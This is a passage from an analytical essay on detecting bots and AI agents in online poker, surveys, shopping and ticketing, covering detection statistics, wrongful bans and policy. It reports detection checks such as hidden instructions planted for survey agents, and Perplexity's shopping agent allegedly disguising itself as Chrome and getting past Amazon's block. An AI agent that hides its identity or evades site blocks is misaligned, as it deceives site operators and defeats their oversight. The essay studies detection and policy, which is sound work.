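### How long a site has to watch

A poker site can aim for a very low false-positive rate because it can wait for more evidence. The standard method is a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The site keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an account's record fits a bot than a person. It flags the account if the total reaches an upper limit, clears it if the total reaches a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching.

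upper limit = ln(recall ÷ false-positive rate)

lower limit = ln((1 − recall) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate))

To catch 95 per cent of bots and wrongly flag 1 in 10,000 human players, a site would set the upper limit at ln(0.95 ÷ 0.0001), or about 9.2 nats, and the lower limit at about −3. These rates apply approximately to the whole test, even though the site checks the total after every decision.

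In the earlier example of a player copying a solver, each decision added an average of 0.105 nats of evidence, so the site would need about 88 decisions to reach the upper limit. An ordinary player would typically reach the lower limit after about 33 decisions. If the players used for comparison have studied with solvers, each decision by the player copying a solver adds an average of only 0.00084 nats, and the site needs about 10,900 decisions to reach the upper limit.

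Some visitors leave a website before providing much evidence. If a visitor leaves after 20 actions, each action has to provide an average of 0.46 nats, more than four times as much as in the easier poker example. This means each action must be, on average, about 1.6 times as probable for an agent as for a person. This may be achievable, since a click without any mouse movement can provide much more evidence than that against an unpolished agent.

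All these figures assume that every action provides new evidence. But someone who navigates by keyboard may produce 20 actions without mouse movement, all for the same reason. A site that counts 0.46 nats for each will reach 9.2 nats and flag the visitor, although the 20 actions amount to one piece of evidence. Similarly, a poker player may repeat one unusual habit hundreds of times. If ten similar decisions provide only as much information as one, the site needs 880 decisions in the easier example instead of 88.

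### Error rates in online surveys

Much of the evidence about AI-agent detectors outside the laboratory comes from online surveys, which pay respondents and so give people a reason to have an agent answer for them. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) ran detection tests on seven platforms. Depending on the platform, 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

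The proportion of failures that are false accusations depends heavily on how common agents are. Suppose the tests catch nearly every agent, and people at home fail as often as people in the room. On the platform where 6 per cent of participants failed, agents would make up about 3.7 per cent of participants, and nearly four in ten of those who failed would be people. On the platform where 41 per cent failed, about one in 28 of those who failed would be people. If people at home fail more often, perhaps because they are distracted, every platform has fewer agents than this calculation implies.

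*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer agents. Its main detector flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk but no more than 1 per cent on the other nine platforms. The survey company Prolific built the detector and funded the study. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

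A detector that makes no mistakes on 124 people could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. The survey results give a tighter limit. The detector flagged at most 1 per cent of respondents on those nine platforms, so its false-positive rate there can't be much higher than that. But even a rate that low could account for everyone it flagged there, so all of them could have been human. On Mechanical Turk, the detector had probably found old-fashioned scripted bots, because the flagged answers were poor, while the chatbots that the researchers ran for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure.

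Sean Westwood, who built the survey agent that passed nearly every attention check, declined to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that nobody outside the company could test its detector. His objections are a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, though they don't show that the low figures are wrong.

A third test has clearer error rates. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Çelebi, Exley and colleagues gave a video attention check to Prolific respondents and AI agents. The check was passed by 98 per cent of the respondents and 17 per cent of the agents. If 100 of 10,000 respondents were agents, the check would catch 83 of them but also fail about 198 people, so about 30 per cent of those it flagged would be agents.

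No single recall figure covers all AI agents. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each complete a survey 40 times. Three used open-source browser software with a model running on the researchers' own computer, two used the same software with a commercial model, and four were commercial products.

| Check | Local models: share of runs caught | Commercial models with open-source software | Commercial agents |
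|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3 | 8–30% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Attempts to paste text | 0% | 0% | 0% for two, 100% for two |
| Hidden instruction cut off from view | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden checkbox | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |

No check in the table worked on every agent, but reCAPTCHA, paste detection and the hidden instruction together would have caught all 360 runs. However, the combination would also have the false positives of all three. Honest people paste text, and a screen reader may read out the hidden instruction. Rilla and colleagues also hadn't tuned their agents to avoid the checks.

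The share of respondents who use AI varies as widely as the detectors' recall. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found signs of help from a language model in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. These people were using a chatbot, much as poker players use RTA, and none of the 250 participants used an agent that operates a browser.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied AI help with online surveys without using a bot detector. The researchers matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to their 712,930 survey submissions. They used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions. These workers'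 total use of AI may be higher, because many of them also used other AI services. The rate across Prolific may be lower, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

Researchers approved and paid for 99.6 per cent of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help, compared with 99.7 per cent of the others. They paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions to studies whose instructions banned AI. If only rejected submissions count as detected, the researchers caught fewer than 0.5 per cent of the assisted ones. They may have noticed more, since they can pay someone and still discard the answers.

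The workers' longer records showed that 21 of the 408 workers, about 5 per cent, produced 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Removing them would have lowered the share of assisted submissions from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A researcher sees one questionnaire from each person, but Prolific can follow the same account through hundreds of studies, as a poker site follows a player through thousands of hands. Prolific could therefore collect weak evidence from each study until it had enough to act.

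### Wrongful bans and appeals

Appeals can reveal some of a site's mistakes. Chess.com publishes unusually detailed figures, mainly about people who get help from a chess program. From January to March 2025, it closed about 314,000 accounts and reviewed about 28,000 appeals, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The site granted 0.2 per cent of the appeals, or about 56, which is roughly one for every 5,600 closures.

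The 56 successful appeals show only how many errors Chess.com acknowledged, not what share of closures were wrong. Some innocent players may give up and play somewhere else instead of appealing, and some cheats may appeal in the hope of getting lucky. Chess.com also decides the appeals, using evidence that it keeps largely secret so that cheats can't learn from it. The company says that its false-positive rate is a choice, because a stricter standard of proof would leave tens of thousands of cheats on the site.

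A very low false-positive rate can still mean thousands of wrongful bans. Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the site closed 152,000 accounts and closed 0.52 per cent of active users for cheating, which implies about 29 million active users. If, hypothetically, 5 per cent of the closures were mistakes, 7,600 innocent people would have lost their accounts that month, even though the false-positive rate would be only about one in 3,800.

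A single bug can also cause many wrongful bans at once. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reports that one fault may have caused about 8,200 of them on the messaging service. Discord's system wasn't a poker-style bot detector, but any automated detector can have a bug, so a false-positive rate measured before a faulty update may be useless afterward.

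*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI often handles the appeals as well. A person reviewing appeals might notice that thousands of customers were describing the same problem, but a second system that relies on the same data as the first may repeat its mistake.

### Stronger penalties need stronger proof

A site doesn't have to treat everyone it flags in the same way. The evidence it needs depends on how much harm a penalty does to an honest person and how much good it does if the account is a bot:

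required probability that the account is a bot = harm ÷ (harm + good)

If a site considers wrongly seizing someone's balance 99 times as bad as failing to stop a bot, it should be at least 99 per cent sure that a player is a bot before taking the money. Unnecessarily asking a player to pass an extra check might be only a quarter as bad as failing to stop a bot, so the site would need to be just 20 per cent sure before asking.

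If 0.5 per cent of accounts are bots, the site needs 9.9 nats of evidence to be 99 per cent sure that an account is a bot, but only 3.9 to be 20 per cent sure. At 0.105 nats per decision, it could ask for the extra check after about 37 decisions and seize the balance after about 95. At exactly the 20 per cent threshold, four out of five people asked to complete the check would be honest, which is tolerable if it takes ten seconds.

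In October 2026, X began requiring flagged accounts to pass a test showing that a real person was using them, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). Chess.com instead varies the amount of review. Most of its account closures are automatic, 85 per cent by the count above and 90 per cent according to *Titled Review Process Explained*. For titled players, who have more to lose from a public accusation of cheating, a panel first examines the games and other evidence.

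An extra check may be difficult for some people. In *The Chess Roller Coaster*, a player with cerebral palsy describes losing access to a Chess.com account and being offered it back in exchange for a video of the player solving puzzles. The player couldn't make the video because of increased muscle tone. Chess.com later restored the account, but the player didn't know why.

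## Permitted software, forbidden help and authorised agents

Even a site with a perfect detector would have to decide which software to allow. Many honest poker players use software, so sites have never settled this just by separating people from machines, and they have repeatedly changed their rules on how much the software may do.

### From window managers to bots

PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) sets out unusually detailed rules. It sorts software into three groups: programs that players may always use, programs they must close before opening the PokerStars client, and programs they may never use.

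| Software | What it does for the player | PokerStars' rule in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Window manager | Arranges the tables on the screen | Allowed |
| Hotkey script | Turns one key press into a bet of a preset size | Allowed if it ignores the cards and the opponents' actions |
| Heads-up display (HUD) | Shows how often each opponent raises, folds and so on | Allowed if it shows only numbers, almost all from the player's own games |
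| Simple chart | Lists the starting hands worth playing | Allowed |
| Detailed charts, solver | Work out the best play in a precise situation | Only with the client closed |
| Real-time assistance (RTA) | Recommends a play in the current hand | Never |
| Auto-folder | Folds bad hands by itself | Never |
| Bot | Plays the whole game | Never |

Whether a script was permitted depended on what information it used. With one key press, a player could have a script bet 65 per cent of the pot on the flop or 55 per cent on the turn. A script that bet 70 per cent on a flop with two suits and 50 per cent on a flop with three suits broke the rules, because the size of the bet depended on the cards. A script also broke the rules if it only moved a table to another part of the screen when the player received a high pair.

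PokerStars also let programs show the odds the pot was offering and the player's chance of beating a random hand. Programs could not change the colour of the text to show which number was higher, because PokerStars wanted players to make even that simple comparison themselves.

Some of the rules reflected what PokerStars could enforce. Players had to close their solvers whenever the client was open, even if they weren't playing, because the site's detection did not distinguish between playing and merely having the client open. Simple charts remained legal partly because players could print them out. PokerStars accepted a chart if it consisted of one or two tables that would fit on a sheet of A4, but not if it was so comprehensive that unrelated players would play very similarly. Charts like that would also have made honest players harder to tell apart from copies of one bot.

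### Why the rules moved

According to Card Player, an older PokerStars rule defined an unfair advantage as knowing more about other players than one had personally observed. The magazine counted 57 banned programs and another 17 that players could use only with the PokerStars client closed.

By 2015 the sites were more worried about losing casual players. PokerStars stopped HUDs from sorting opponents into types or changing the statistics they displayed to suit the situation. *PokerStars Muzzles Third Party Software* (2015) describes the changes as part of an effort to make online poker friendlier to casual players. Tony Dunst, a professional who represented partypoker, said professionals' tools had made the games "too difficult for new players to survive", according to *PartyPoker To Make Changes For Fairer Competition*.

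Some regular players doubted this explanation. The Riceman (2016), in *Recent/ Proposed Changes On Pokerstars*, wrote that he rarely used his HUD against casual players because he had too few hands on them. He used it mainly against other regulars and relied on it to play several tables at once.

Seating scripts are better evidence that the sites wanted to protect weak players. These programs look for tables with weak opponents and take a seat, but they don't play poker, so a rule that only required a human to play the cards would have allowed them. PokerStars at first only restricted them, then banned them from cash games because they were blocking tables, according to *Online Poker Seating Scripts*. CoinPoker permanently closed several accounts for using them in October 2025, Card Player reported.

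Sites still disagree about whether to allow HUDs. ACR Poker allows them, according to PokerInfluencers' *ACR Poker Review* (2026), while GGPoker now bans all third-party poker software because of the superuser scandal.

### Whose decision is it?

In August 2020, GGPoker listed bots, real-time solvers and "advanced charts" together as grounds for confiscating a player's money, according to *GGPoker Breaks Silence on Banned Player Controversy* (2020). Card Player notes that GGPoker banned players for real-time assistance (RTA) the following month but did not name any of them.

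The accusation against Fedor Kruse, which led to those bans, shows that RTA may differ little from a chart. *GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance* (2020) describes his alleged "dream machine" as a database of thousands of situations solved in advance, which would make it a very large chart.

GGPoker's terms require players to make every decision "solely" by themselves, according to Patrickson. ACR Poker took the same position in its statement on an RTA case in September 2026: "Every decision at an ACR Poker table must be made by the player." This rule is harder to apply than it sounds.

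A player can memorise the moves a solver program recommends and repeat them at the table. Sites allow this because the player consulted the program before the game. If the player instead reads the same moves from a chart on the wall, they may be cheating. Under PokerStars' 2015 rules, that would depend on how detailed the chart was. Inspecting the player's computer won't reveal a paper chart, and the hand history will look the same either way.

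A player can also break the rule without software, by taking a friend's advice. Buzzcut, who reached a GGPoker final table in October 2025, accused an opponent of sharing his screen with other players and taking their advice during the game. This is one rival's allegation, but if it were true, a bot detector would have correctly classed the opponent as human. Live poker has the same problem. Card Player's *European Poker Tour Bans Solvers In Tournament Area* reports that the tour extended its ban on solvers to spectators, who could otherwise look up a hand and pass the answer to a player.

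A professional player sponsored by ACR posted a picture showing the online solver GTO Wizard open between his poker tables. He said he was checking hands for players he backed financially, and offered to let GTO Wizard's staff review his own play, according to the newsletter writer Emils. If a site bans having a solver open during play, it doesn't have to prove who made the player's decisions. The ban is stricter than the principle that players should make their own decisions, because it also covers solvers opened for other reasons, but a site has some chance of enforcing it.

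### Amazon v. Perplexity

A poker player who lets a program decide is cheating the other players, whereas a customer who lets an agent choose a kettle is usually just saving time. In the United States, Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting in court over who decides whether such an agent may use Amazon's online store.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop through a customer's Amazon account. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome, and that when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version that got past the block within 24 hours. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use a browser name that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

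Amazon argues that a company offering to buy things from other businesses should do so openly and accept it if those businesses refuse, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. Kaba's letter also warned that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that criminals could trick it into giving away customers' data.

Perplexity answered that the assistant works for the user, and that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about showing customers advertisements. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon was also protecting its own AI tools. Even if these accusations are true, they don't reduce the security risk.

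Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's.

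On appeal, Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in an address. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon replied that Perplexity's own servers were sending the assistant instructions for moving around the shop. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users of agents into criminals.

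A poker site takes almost the opposite view, refusing to treat a tool's decision as the player's own. But the court was deciding only who accesses the shop when a customer uses an agent, not whether Amazon has to let the agent in. The court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 10 September, the appeals court refused to reconsider its decision, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also plans to block Google's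 and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Perplexity has therefore won the argument over computer-fraud law for now, but its users may still be breaking their contracts with Amazon.

### Four ways to treat automation

Poker sites usually ban bots outright. A ban suits a site whose honest visitors have little reason to send a program, but the site then has to look for programs that their operators hide. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 16* legally requires a site that prohibits certain software to take measures to deter, prevent and detect it.

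A site can instead require users to declare automation. The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, make exchanges identify which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm produced each one and who is responsible. Traders supply this information with their orders. An order counts as algorithmic if a program decides details such as its timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. An order that a program only passes on doesn't count, a distinction close to the one PokerStars made for hotkeys.

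The European system has a good chance of getting honest declarations because exchanges admit the algorithms that firms declare, and firms that misreport risk penalties. Amazon's conditions of use also require agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity had little reason to comply because identifying its assistant would have made the assistant easier to block. An agent credential wouldn't change that incentive.

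Some sites admit programs to a separate area. Lichess, a free chess site, gives bots special accounts with a visible label. These bots can play people who accept a challenge, but they can't join the pools in which the site pairs human players. In 2014 Microgaming's poker network did something similar for HUDs, offering ordinary tables for players who used them and anonymous tables for those who wanted to avoid them. Sites can also limit how much a program does. MiFID II requires exchanges to cap the number of orders a trader submits relative to completed trades.

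Separate areas for bots suit a chess programmer who just wants to test one, but they wouldn't satisfy a poker bot's operator, who makes money from weak human players.

The remaining policy is to judge visitors by what they do rather than what they are. US law bans "spoofing", which means placing orders in a market while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. In 2015 a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia, who had used a program to do this within fractions of a second. Using a program was legal, so the prosecutors had to prove what he intended it to do. A shop could similarly penalise any visitor, human or AI agent, that hoards stock or abuses refunds.

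This policy is better for people whose input looks automated, because the site never has to guess whether they are human. But it can't protect a survey. An agent may answer politely and consistently, without breaking any rule of conduct, but its answers are still useless to a researcher who wants to know what people think.

### Redesigning the game

A site can also make automation less profitable, so that undetected automation matters less. In October 2015 partypoker began seating players at random at tables that matched their preferences, and hid opponents' names until the first hand, according to SBC News' *partypoker rolls out ecology changes* (2015). It also planned to stop players from downloading their hand histories, which tracking programs need. ACR Poker's redesign stopped players from choosing which waiting list to join based on who was at the table, according to Focus Gaming News'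 *Americas Cardroom Ushers changes name to ACR Poker*.

Fully anonymous tables go further and remove most of a HUD's value. Suppose an opponent plays 24 per cent of hands. After 5,000 hands, a HUD would usually show a figure within about one percentage point of that. If the record restarts at every table, the HUD may have only 80 hands after an hour, and could easily show anything from 15 to 33 per cent.

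Anonymity hurts a bot that plays close to equilibrium much less, because its strategy doesn't depend on knowing the opponent. It may even help the bot avoid detection. A player and a tracking website exposed the 2010 ring by comparing its accounts, which they could not have done at anonymous tables without downloadable histories. The poker site would have had to find the ring by itself.

Matching players by skill would hurt bots more. A winning bot would face equally strong players, so on average it would break even before the rake and lose money after it. But honest professionals would lose money too. Win rates also take a very long time to measure, and a bot's operator could lose a few games on purpose or start again with a new account.

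Other designs remove the advantage of speed. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that stock exchanges execute orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders would gain almost nothing by being a millionth of a second faster. A shop with 500 pairs of limited-edition trainers could hold a draw instead of selling them to whoever clicks first. If 10,000 people each entered once and one operator entered with 1,000 accounts, the operator would win about 45 pairs on average, whereas a fast program might have bought all 500 in an ordinary sale. The draw still rewards multi-accounting, so the shop would have to check that each entrant was a different person.

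### Human-only spaces and the right to delegate

The case for human-only spaces is strongest when participants want to deal with other people. Poker players risk their money against another person's judgement, and a pollster pays for another person's opinion. Someone who delegates that judgement or opinion to a machine changes what everyone else gets. In poker, it may also force others to use software, because unaided players tend to lose to solver users. A ban protects people who would prefer to play without software, although enforcing it means watching everyone and sometimes accusing the wrong person.

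Buying a kettle through an agent is different from playing poker with one, because the shop gets its money and other customers lose nothing unless stock is short. People have always been able to send a friend to the shop, and a blind customer may find an agent much easier to use than a badly designed page. The digital-rights group EFF supported Perplexity in court, arguing that users operate the assistant. If a large shop can refuse every agent except its own, it can also decide whose recommendations its customers see.

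The shop has legitimate interests too. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, says that website owners need the power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, but will claim more power than they need. If every site can forbid agents in its terms, people may have to check those terms before sending an agent anywhere. For ordinary shopping, a reasonable compromise would require agents to identify themselves and let shops refuse them only for specific harm, such as overloading the site or exposing passwords. Amazon would have to give up some control over what its customers see, and Perplexity would have to stop passing its assistant off as Chrome.

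Some delegation should be acceptable even in a human-only poker room. A player with a tremor could choose every fold and raise but let software press the buttons. This would satisfy ACR's rule that the player must make every decision.

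## Player investigations, penalties and the sites' own incentives

A ban on bots deters their operators only if the site enforces it, and enforcement takes staff time, reduces the rake the site collects and sometimes requires refunds. A site with good detection tools can therefore still have reasons not to use them fully.

### From a flag to a refund

European Business Magazine describes a procedure in which software flags an account, and a team of former professional players and data scientists reviews it before closing it. The former players can recognise an unusual but human style of play, and the data scientists can work out whether luck would explain the account's statistics.

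The reviewers must also decide when to act. If they close one account immediately, the operator may guess how it was detected and withdraw the money from the others. If they wait to find the rest of the ring, as PokerStars did in 2010, customers keep losing money to the bots. During a two-week wait, ten bots that each win $20 a day would take $2,800.

When a site closes a bot operator's accounts, it can seize the money left in them. Staff use the hand histories to estimate how much each opponent lost. The seized money may not cover those losses, because the operator has been making withdrawals. If a bot won $1,800 and its account held $500 when the site closed it, a site that refunds only what it seizes can return about 28 cents for each dollar lost. The site could pay the rest itself, but then every bot it found would cost it money, which would give it less incentive to look for them.

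Sites differ in what they refund. In April 2019, the Winning Poker Network adopted a policy on reimbursing players who had lost to bots. The network said on a forum that it had published the names of eight disabled accounts and of the players it had refunded (ACR Rep, 2019, *Important annoucnement from WPN*). But the network's ACR Poker refused refunds in the 2026 superuser scandal (Conneller, 2026, *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May Have Cost Players Up to $4M*). The attacker had broken into the victims' computers, not ACR's, which may explain the difference. The site that had confiscated $100,000 from the suspected cheat did refund the cheated players, Richards reports.

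A player who thinks a ban was a mistake usually has to start with the dispute procedure in the site's own terms. That was the first place to look for a remedy when a Card Player columnist asked whether GGPoker could ban someone just for winning. British customers can also take a complaint to an outside dispute service, and the regulator monitors those complaints, according to *Poker Sites UK*, the Gambling Commission's answer to a freedom of information request. QQPK is licensed in Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, and its customers may have no comparable outside service.

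### What a closed account costs the operator

An operator who loses an account can open or buy another, so what matters is whether the average account earns more than it costs:

profit per account = winnings before closure − cost of the account − balance seized

The winnings should include rakeback, which the poker sites themselves pay to players. By SEON's count, it made up 18 per cent of the income of the bot farm in the 2020 leak.

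In an invented example, a bot wins $20 a day. Each account costs $300, including a payment to the person whose identity papers it uses, and holds $500 when the site closes it.

| Invented example | Winnings | Account cost | Balance seized | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed after 90 days | $1,800 | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Closed after 40 days | $800 | $300 | $500 | $0 |
| Closed after 30 days | $600 | $300 | $500 | −$200 |
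| Closed after 90 days, more expensive account | $1,800 | $1,300 | $500 | $0 |

Detection doesn't have to be very good to make this business unprofitable. If the site closes the accounts of 2.5 per cent of the remaining bots each day, they last 40 days on average and the operator breaks even. At a slightly higher rate, the operator would lose money. If an account cost $1,100 instead of $300, the operator would break even at a closure rate of 1.25 per cent a day.

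A few long-lived accounts can undo this. Suppose the site closes nine out of ten bot accounts after 30 days but never detects the tenth, which plays for two years. The nine lose $200 each and the tenth makes $14,300, so together they earn $12,500. The bot operator can also set up the next ten accounts like the one that survived. In this example, finding the bots that escape for years matters far more than closing the others a few days sooner.

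The site can also put more of the operator's money at risk by delaying withdrawals. If it held a new account's winnings for the first month, the operator in the example would have another $600 to lose. Honest winners would also have to wait for their money.

*Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters* describes plans to bar online cheats from the World Series of Poker, the best-known series of live tournaments. A ban would hurt a professional who cheats under a real name, but it would have little effect on a bot farm that plays under rented names.

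### Bot Farm Corporation

The Bot Farm Corporation (BF Corp) stayed in business for years while sites tried to remove its bots. Most of what is known about it comes from *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024), a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, and from interviews Chellel gave afterwards.

The group started with human players. Students in the Siberian city of Omsk borrowed money from their parents and staked friends who played online, in return for a cut of the profits. They practised with dried pasta as chips, and the winner got a meal. Within a year or two, about 50 students were coming to a dormitory each evening to play through the night, according to an extract in Longreads (2024).

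Their software, which they called "the brain", could play thousands of games a day instead of a few hundred. By 2012 it was making money on every major poker site, according to *Behind the Curtain*, PokerNews' interview with Chellel. The students then franchised it. Partners ran their own bot farms and paid BF Corp a share of their winnings, Chellel told Bloomberg.

Franchising probably also moved much of the risk to the partners. In the invented example, a partner who gives the developer 30 per cent of the winnings and loses the account after 30 days has lost $380, while the developer has collected $180.

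Whenever sites introduced a new defence, the developers found a way past it. Chellel told PokerNews that the group's real skill was building a bot that "wins just enough and looks like a human", which is harder than making software that plays almost unbeatable poker. A weaker bot can make more money if it lasts longer. In the invented figures, a bot that wins only $12 a day but lasts 200 days makes $1,600 after costs, compared with $1,000 for the one that wins $20 a day and lasts 90.

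BF Corp grew into a company with a human resources department that recruited mathematics, physics and economics students from top Russian universities. Eventually it dropped the franchises and sold the bot to any buyer.

Its founders later set up Deeplay, which sells to poker operators instead of players. PokerNews dates the company to 2020, with offices in Novosibirsk and St Petersburg. When Chellel met three of the bot's creators in Armenia, they told him they now wanted to be part of the solution, and one said they were "in a capitalism game" whose rules they hadn't made.

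### Bots that keep the tables busy

At some hours, private poker clubs don't have enough people to fill their tables. Chellel found that some clubs invited bots because customers who log on and see empty tables leave. On its website, Deeplay calls its products "robot animators" and promises that non-professional players will lose less and stay in the game longer. According to PokerNews, an operator can adjust the bots so that customers win often enough to keep playing but still lose in the long run.

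Clubs were the main customers, but Chellel believes that new poker sites use such bots too, since a new site has no other easy way to fill its tables. He is inferring this and doesn't name a site. Agrawal does promote his own company's bots to operators for this purpose, writing in *The Rise of AI Poker Bots* that they "make the platforms look active even when they are not".

A site that takes a cut of every hand, called the rake, usually has a reason to remove outsiders' bots, because the rake disappears if recreational players give up. Chellel argues this in a passage quoted in Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024). But an empty club earns no rake, so its owner may prefer a table with four bots to an empty one.

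If the club owns the bots, it also keeps what they win. When a customer loses $100 at a table of these bots, the club gets all of it, partly as rake and partly as the bots' winnings. The club is both the customer's host and opponent, and its server holds the data on everyone's cards. The club could remove the deception by labelling the bots, as Lichess does, but customers who came to play against people might leave.

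### Players who found the bots

Players who lose money to bots have a strong motive to find them, and those who keep hand histories have the evidence. In 2025 and 2026, players repeatedly alerted a site to suspected bots.

Forum user bob19123, who spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bots, sent his evidence to WPT Global's security team. The site confiscated funds from the bots it banned. According to Brzozowski, his reward was about $500, and the site didn't reimburse his own losses. He went public after months without clear answers about how many accounts the site had banned and when it would pay refunds. A representative replied that refunds typically take at least three months.

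In January 2026, Martin Zamani exposed a bot farm in a social media post that drew more than 724,000 views. Within hours, one operator banned 98 accounts and redistributed $156,446, or about $1,600 per account, according to European Business Magazine. The magazine doesn't name the operator or explain how Zamani found the farm. The speed of the bans suggests that the operator already suspected the accounts or could easily confirm the evidence, though the publicity may also have made it act faster.

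In the larger QQPK investigation, forum members reviewed about 4.18 million hand histories from July to October 2026 and flagged 2,587 accounts. They said they weren't accusing the operator of involvement, and they asked for an independent security review. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* reports that QQPK promised $300,000 in compensation after banning 724 accounts. If the anonymous analyst was right that bots played 17.5 million hands, the fund amounts to less than two cents per bot hand.

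In September 2026, the poker coach Patrick Howard did a similar search of 32,780 hands and flagged the player at the centre of the superuser scandal.

The sites may already have been watching some of these accounts, and might have acted without outside help. Successful investigations also get more attention than mistaken ones, and Americas Cardroom said it had cleared over half of the players on the 2024 list. But the sites had records of every hand, while the players had only partial records, so it is hard to excuse a site that needed a customer to spend four months finding 130 bots.

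### Secret methods and public evidence

If a site publishes its exact tests, a developer can run a new bot against them before risking any money. In the invented example, a leak that kept accounts open for 90 days instead of 30 would turn a loss of $200 into a profit of $1,000. If the tests are secret, the developer has to experiment with real accounts, and each failure costs $800 in account fees and seized money.

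But secrecy also means customers can't tell a site with effective detection from one that does very little. The analyst who studied QQPK published the account names so others could check the work. That was possible because third-party tracking software had collected the hands. GGPoker's ban on such software was understandable after the malware attack, but it leaves few people outside the company able to examine its games.

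Tracking data can help bot developers too. WPT Global's representative accused the tracking program Hand2Note of working with Deeplay to collect data, train bots and run them. Brzozowski quotes the accusation without giving evidence for it. Whether or not it is true, millions of hand histories would help anyone trying to build a bot that plays like the average customer.

A site could keep its tests secret but release old hands after several months, with a consistent false name for each player. Analysts could still look for accounts that play alike, and the data would be less useful for exploiting a particular opponent, though developers could still train bots on it. The site could also let an outside auditor inspect its bot detection without publishing anything a bot's operator could use. In Britain, approved test houses already audit gambling sites every year, but the Gambling Commission's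 description of those audits covers the games themselves and doesn't mention bots.

Publishing the names of banned accounts, as the Winning Poker Network did in 2019, lets victims check whether they played against one. It also makes a false accusation much worse for a player who uses the same name everywhere.

### Ticket sellers and the BOTS Act

Ticket sellers have a similar conflict of interest when they also run a resale market. Suppose a seller charges a 10 per cent fee on every sale. If a fan buys a $100 ticket and uses it, the seller earns $10. If a broker buys it and resells it for $250 on the seller's own resale site, the seller earns $35. (These figures are invented.)

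In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get round a ticket seller's security measures or purchase limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, rarely used it at first. Its August 2025 lawsuit against the broker Key Investment Group was only the second time in nearly a decade that it had enforced the law, according to the National Consumers League.

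A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. According to Fortune (2025), they alleged that brokers used fake accounts to buy millions of dollars' worth of tickets and resold them on Ticketmaster's platform at a large markup. They also alleged that Ticketmaster chose to "turn a blind eye" because it earns money from resales, according to Claims Journal (2025). The FTC calls this tacit coordination with the brokers.

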